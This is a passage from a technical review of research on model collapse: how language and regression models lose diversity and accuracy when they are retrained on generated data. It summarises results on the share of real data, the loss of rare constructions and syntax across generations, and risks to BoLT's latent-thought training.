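Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared later models with the first one in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). In their linear regression model, with a fixed amount of new data per round, the error due to noise grows in proportion to the number of rounds if new data replaces the old. If new data is added to the old, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its first value. They found the same contrast when they trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that served as the "real" data but was itself written by larger language models.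 This does not necessarily conflict with the decline that Alemohammad and colleagues saw despite a fixed set of real images, because an error that rises by up to 64% before levelling off would look like a steady decline in quality in a short experiment.

Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, also compare a model's error with the error it would have had with the same amount of real data, and they define collapse as the ratio growing without limit. They study groups of models that learn from each other, and call a source stable if it no longer changes, as with real data or a finished model. For regression and several related methods, they prove that a model collapses if it learns, directly or through others, from a model that receives nothing from a stable source. A model trained mostly on real data can therefore collapse if a small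 constant share of its data comes from a loop of models with no stable source, and a model can be safe even if all its training data is generated. Accumulation counts as safe here only because the number of batches is fixed in advance. If batches kept being added, the ratio of 160 in the example would keep growing.

Two other results concern a fixed fraction of real data. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on their own Data* that a model's parameters stay near the best ones if the first model is good and the share of real data is large enough. Their experiments used image generators. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Strong Model Collapse* that even a very small share of synthetic data can cause collapse.

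These results are about different kinds of harm. Dohmatob and colleagues studied regression with synthetic data that has a constant bias, and they say a model has collapsed when more training data stops reducing its error. Suppose the true average is 10, the synthetic data averages 11, and 1% of the data is synthetic. The estimate then settles at 10.01 however much data there is. That error is tiny and does not build up over rounds. The same model could count as collapsed by this measure and as stable by the one Bertrand and colleagues use.

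*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) summarises the evidence as showing that small fixed shares of real data are insufficient, but that enough human data can prevent collapse. When finite sampling is the only source of error, the number of real examples per round matters more than their share. If 1% of each round's samples are fresh real text, 27% of the diversity is preserved in the long run with 20 samples per round, compared with about 98% with 2,000 samples, 20 of which are real. A small share could therefore be enough for a developer with a large dataset, unless the sampling settings or the training favour common content. The errors this causes do not shrink as the dataset grows.

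### What standard training can recover

Accumulation also works for a much wider class of models. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, studied repeated maximum likelihood, in which each round fits the parameters that make all the data so far most probable. Under standard statistical assumptions, the estimates stay close to the truth even as the share of real data approaches zero. They also showed that without some such assumptions, collapse can happen very quickly even though the original data is still there. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Synthetic Data* that Barzilai and Shamir's main result requires the sample size to grow with the number of rounds.

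Amin and colleagues study a harder case, in which real and synthetic data arrive mixed together and nobody can tell them apart. When estimating an average, weighting every example equally works well if less than half of the new data is synthetic. Doubling the number of rounds then roughly halves the variance of the estimate, as it would with purely real data. If 90% of the new data is synthetic, halving the variance takes about 32 times as many rounds. If all of it is synthetic, the variance rises towards π²/6 times its initial value, so using only the first real batch would be better.

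Classification is worse, because the error may never disappear even though correct labels keep arriving. Suppose one kind of input is so rare that the first dataset has a 37% chance of missing it. If it is missed, the first model's label for it is a guess and may be wrong. In later rounds, some examples of this input carry the true label and others carry the model's wrong one. Standard training learns the majority label, so if more than half of the new labels are synthetic, the wrong label may stay in the majority forever. In the random process used in the proof, the probability of this is 2α − 1, where α is the synthetic share, so it is 20% when 60% of the labels are synthetic and 80% when 90% are.

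This limit comes from the training method, because the data still contains enough information. A label that contradicts the previous model must be real, since the model could not have produced it. Amin and colleagues use this to design a method whose error does approach zero for any synthetic share below 100%. The method needs access to the previous model and an estimate of the synthetic share. It also assumes that a perfect classifier exists and that the real labels contain no mistakes, which is seldom true of text.

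In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) asked whether a generator can still learn to produce valid new sentences when an opponent mixes the generator's past outputs into the examples. The replayed outputs make no difference if the generator must succeed after a fixed number of examples that is the same for every possible language, but they can make an otherwise solvable task impossible if that number may depend on the language. A generator could meet either standard while producing a very narrow range of sentences, so the theory covers validity but not the loss of variety, which is most of what model collapse usually means.

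### Ten generations of LLaMA-2 and Mistral

This theory does not predict which parts of a language disappear first. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied this question in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, using LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and they fine-tuned the original base model on these continuations. Only the data carried over from one generation to the next, as in BoLT's fixed-text experiment.

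Their main measure is compositionality, the tendency of sentences with similar meanings to have similar structures. For example, sentences about giving would all put the giver, the gift and the recipient in the same order. They calculated how closely differences in meaning matched differences in grammatical form across many pairs of sentences. A second measure, COGS, tests whether a model can handle familiar words in new combinations. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2 without a filter.

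| Generation | Start | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositionality | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| COGS accuracy | 34% | 36% | 39% | 35% | 28% | 21% |

Both measures rose for three generations, then fell below their starting values. Mistral also peaked in the third generation. Keeping a random 70% of the texts made no real difference, but keeping the 70% that a larger model rated best held LLaMA-2's compositionality at 0.48.

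Rare constructions lost the most diversity. The researchers divided 50 sentence constructions into four groups by frequency, and by generation ten the rarest group retained 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common group. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence structures. In English, irregular verb forms became 43% less common, with "wringed" replacing rare forms such as "wrung" by the third generation. Verb forms also became more regular in German and Turkish.

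Finite samples can hardly explain losses this large. A construction that occurs once in a hundred passages would appear about 500 times per generation, and over ten generations chance would typically change its frequency by about 14%, in either direction. The sampling settings are a more likely cause. Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 and nucleus sampling at 95%, the same settings that removed the rare phrasing in the example above. Compositionality peaked in the second generation at a temperature of 0.5 and in the fourth at 1.0, which fits this explanation. The peak also came earlier with only 5,000 passages, so the amount of data evidently matters too.

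Guo and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a theory of how human languages evolve. A language grows simpler and more regular as it passes from learner to learner, and it ends up too simple to be expressive unless people need it to communicate. In self-training, the quality filter partly takes the place of that need. The fall may not be inevitable. According to *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, successive networks trained on generated data can settle on a structured dataset instead of degrading, though these networks are much simpler than language models.

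### Surface markers and deep syntax

Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, argues that the complexity of a construction matters more than its rarity. Liu trained five small models on their own text for ten rounds, starting each round from the previous round's model, and tracked 17 features of the text. Each feature has a depth from 0 to 3, based on how many nested grammatical relations it requires. "However" has depth 0, a regular past tense 1, a passive 2 and a subjunctive 3.

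In GPT-2, connecting words such as "however" and "moreover" became more than twice as common, while questions fell by 92%, passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%. The pattern was less clear in the Pythia models. The next table shows the average change in frequency at each depth for the four models with reported averages.

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | +25% | −10% | −47% | −53% |
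| Pythia-410M | +252% | +79% | +25% | −71% |
| Pythia-1.4B | +200% | +50% | +131% | −44% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +345% | +51% | −3% | +4% |

Deeper features tended to do worse than shallow ones, which is a weaker claim than the paper's subtitle, "Deep Syntax Dies". As a group, the depth-2 features collapsed only in GPT-2, and depth 3 contains just one feature. In Pythia-1.4B the depth-2 features rose by 131%, but mainly because of a burst of parentheses, and without them the figure is 12%. Across all five models, depth correlated with rate of decline at 0.54, compared with 0.23 for a feature's original frequency. For GPT-2 alone, the correlation with depth was 0.37, which could be due to chance. When Liu trained GPT-2 on fresh human text instead, the correlation was practically zero, so continued training alone does not produce the pattern.

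Exclamation marks have depth 0 but almost disappeared from GPT-2's text. Liu explains this by their low starting rate, about 1.0 per 1,000 tokens. But hedging words such as "perhaps" started at a similar rate, 1.2, and became 44% more common. A simpler explanation is that the text drifted towards an essay style, which has many hedges and few exclamations. All 32 prompts were plain statements, which probably encouraged this drift.

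The growth of surface markers also depended on the sampling settings. With plain sampling at temperature 1, features of depth 0 and 1 each fell by about 11% over five generations, and those of depth 2 fell by 27%. The main experiment used nucleus sampling and a penalty on repeated words, and the penalty may also help explain why GPT-2's vocabulary became more varied. Average word length and the depth of the sentence trees also rose, so the text looked richer by common measures of complexity. But the model's perplexity on its own text fell from 41 to 13, a sign that its writing had become much more predictable.

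### Denoising against forgetting

In Guo and colleagues' results, a model improves before it declines. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) derives the same pattern for linear regression with more coefficients than examples. The first model learns from noisy real data. Each later model learns from new inputs, which the previous model labels without added noise.

Because there are fewer examples than coefficients, each round can determine the model in only some directions, and whatever lies outside them is lost. The noise from the first dataset is spread over all directions, so every round removes a large part of it. The real signal lies mostly in directions along which the inputs vary strongly, and it fades more slowly. If there are ρ times as many coefficients as examples and the inputs vary s times as much along the signal's direction as along the others, the share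 of the signal that survives after t rounds is

[s / (s + ρ − 1)]^(t+1)

while each round divides the inherited noise by ρ. With ρ = 2 and s = 25, a round removes half of the noise and about 4% of the signal. The table applies their formulas to this case, with a true signal of size 1 and a noise variance of 4.

| Rounds of self-training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
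| Error from noise | 4.04 | 2.05 | 1.06 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Error from lost signal | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 1.10 | 3.07 |
| Total error | 4.07 | 2.19 | 1.37 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 3.11 |

The best model comes after three rounds. With more rounds, the error approaches 25, the error of a model that has lost the signal completely. The procedure cannot distinguish a weak signal from noise, so the two disappear at nearly the same rate. Rare but correct content is at risk for the same reason. If every round has at least as many examples as coefficients, each model copies the previous one exactly and the error stays the same.

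Wu and colleagues found the same U-shaped error curve for an image classifier trained on moderately noisy labels. They also proposed a way to estimate the best stopping point without separate test data, though it relies on the original real examples.

The removal of noise might also explain the rise in compositionality. Guo and colleagues reject this explanation because compositionality also rose when they started from 50,000 artificial texts with perfectly regular grammar. But in that run it rose only from 0.52 to 0.54 before falling to 0.33. Their base models had also learned from ordinary, irregular text before the experiment, so the models themselves could still have contained noise.

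### Whether latent thoughts narrow too

Unlike all these experiments, training with latent thoughts keeps the original text in every example, so rare words and facts in the corpus stay in the training data whatever the model writes about them. This probably helps explain why BoLT's predictions of unseen text kept improving over four rounds, while the OLMo models that trained only on their own text got worse at predicting real text.

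The thoughts have no such protection, because after the warm start every thought comes from the previous round's model and each new set replaces the old one. BoLT's handling of thoughts therefore resembles replacement, which loses the most diversity in the phrasing example. Restarting from the original TinyLlama each time is not enough to protect diversity, since Guo and colleagues also restarted from the base model and still saw diversity decline. Prompting each thought with real text is not enough either, since real text also prompted every continuation in the OPT experiment.

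Several features of BoLT should nevertheless slow the narrowing:

- The corpus of 1.92 billion tokens probably produces around ten million thoughts per round. A type of thought that occurs once in a million would still appear about ten times.
- BoLT samples at temperature 1, which avoids the systematic loss that a lower temperature causes.
- The selection weights favour thoughts that the model proposes too rarely compared with its own posterior, as long as it still proposes them at all.
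- Each thought has to help predict a particular passage, so a varied corpus calls for varied thoughts.

Imperfect training remains a risk, and so do mistakes that nothing in the text contradicts. The closest theoretical parallel is the classification problem that Amin and colleagues studied, with real inputs and generated labels. Their improved method detects errors when a real label disagrees with the model's, but BoLT has no real thoughts to compare with the generated ones. Its thoughts can be checked only indirectly, by how well they help predict the passage. If two thoughts help equally, one can crowd out the other over the rounds even if it is wrong.

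Such a change might not show up for a long time in likelihood or test accuracy, the measures that Ruan and colleagues reported. A more direct test would be to sort the thoughts from each round by type (such as definitions, worked steps, analogies and counterexamples) and check whether the rare types become rarer on the same passages. A second run could keep the thoughts from earlier rounds and add the new ones, much as SynPro does with its synthetic texts. If the rare types survived only in that run, their loss in the first run would probably be due to replacing the old thoughts.
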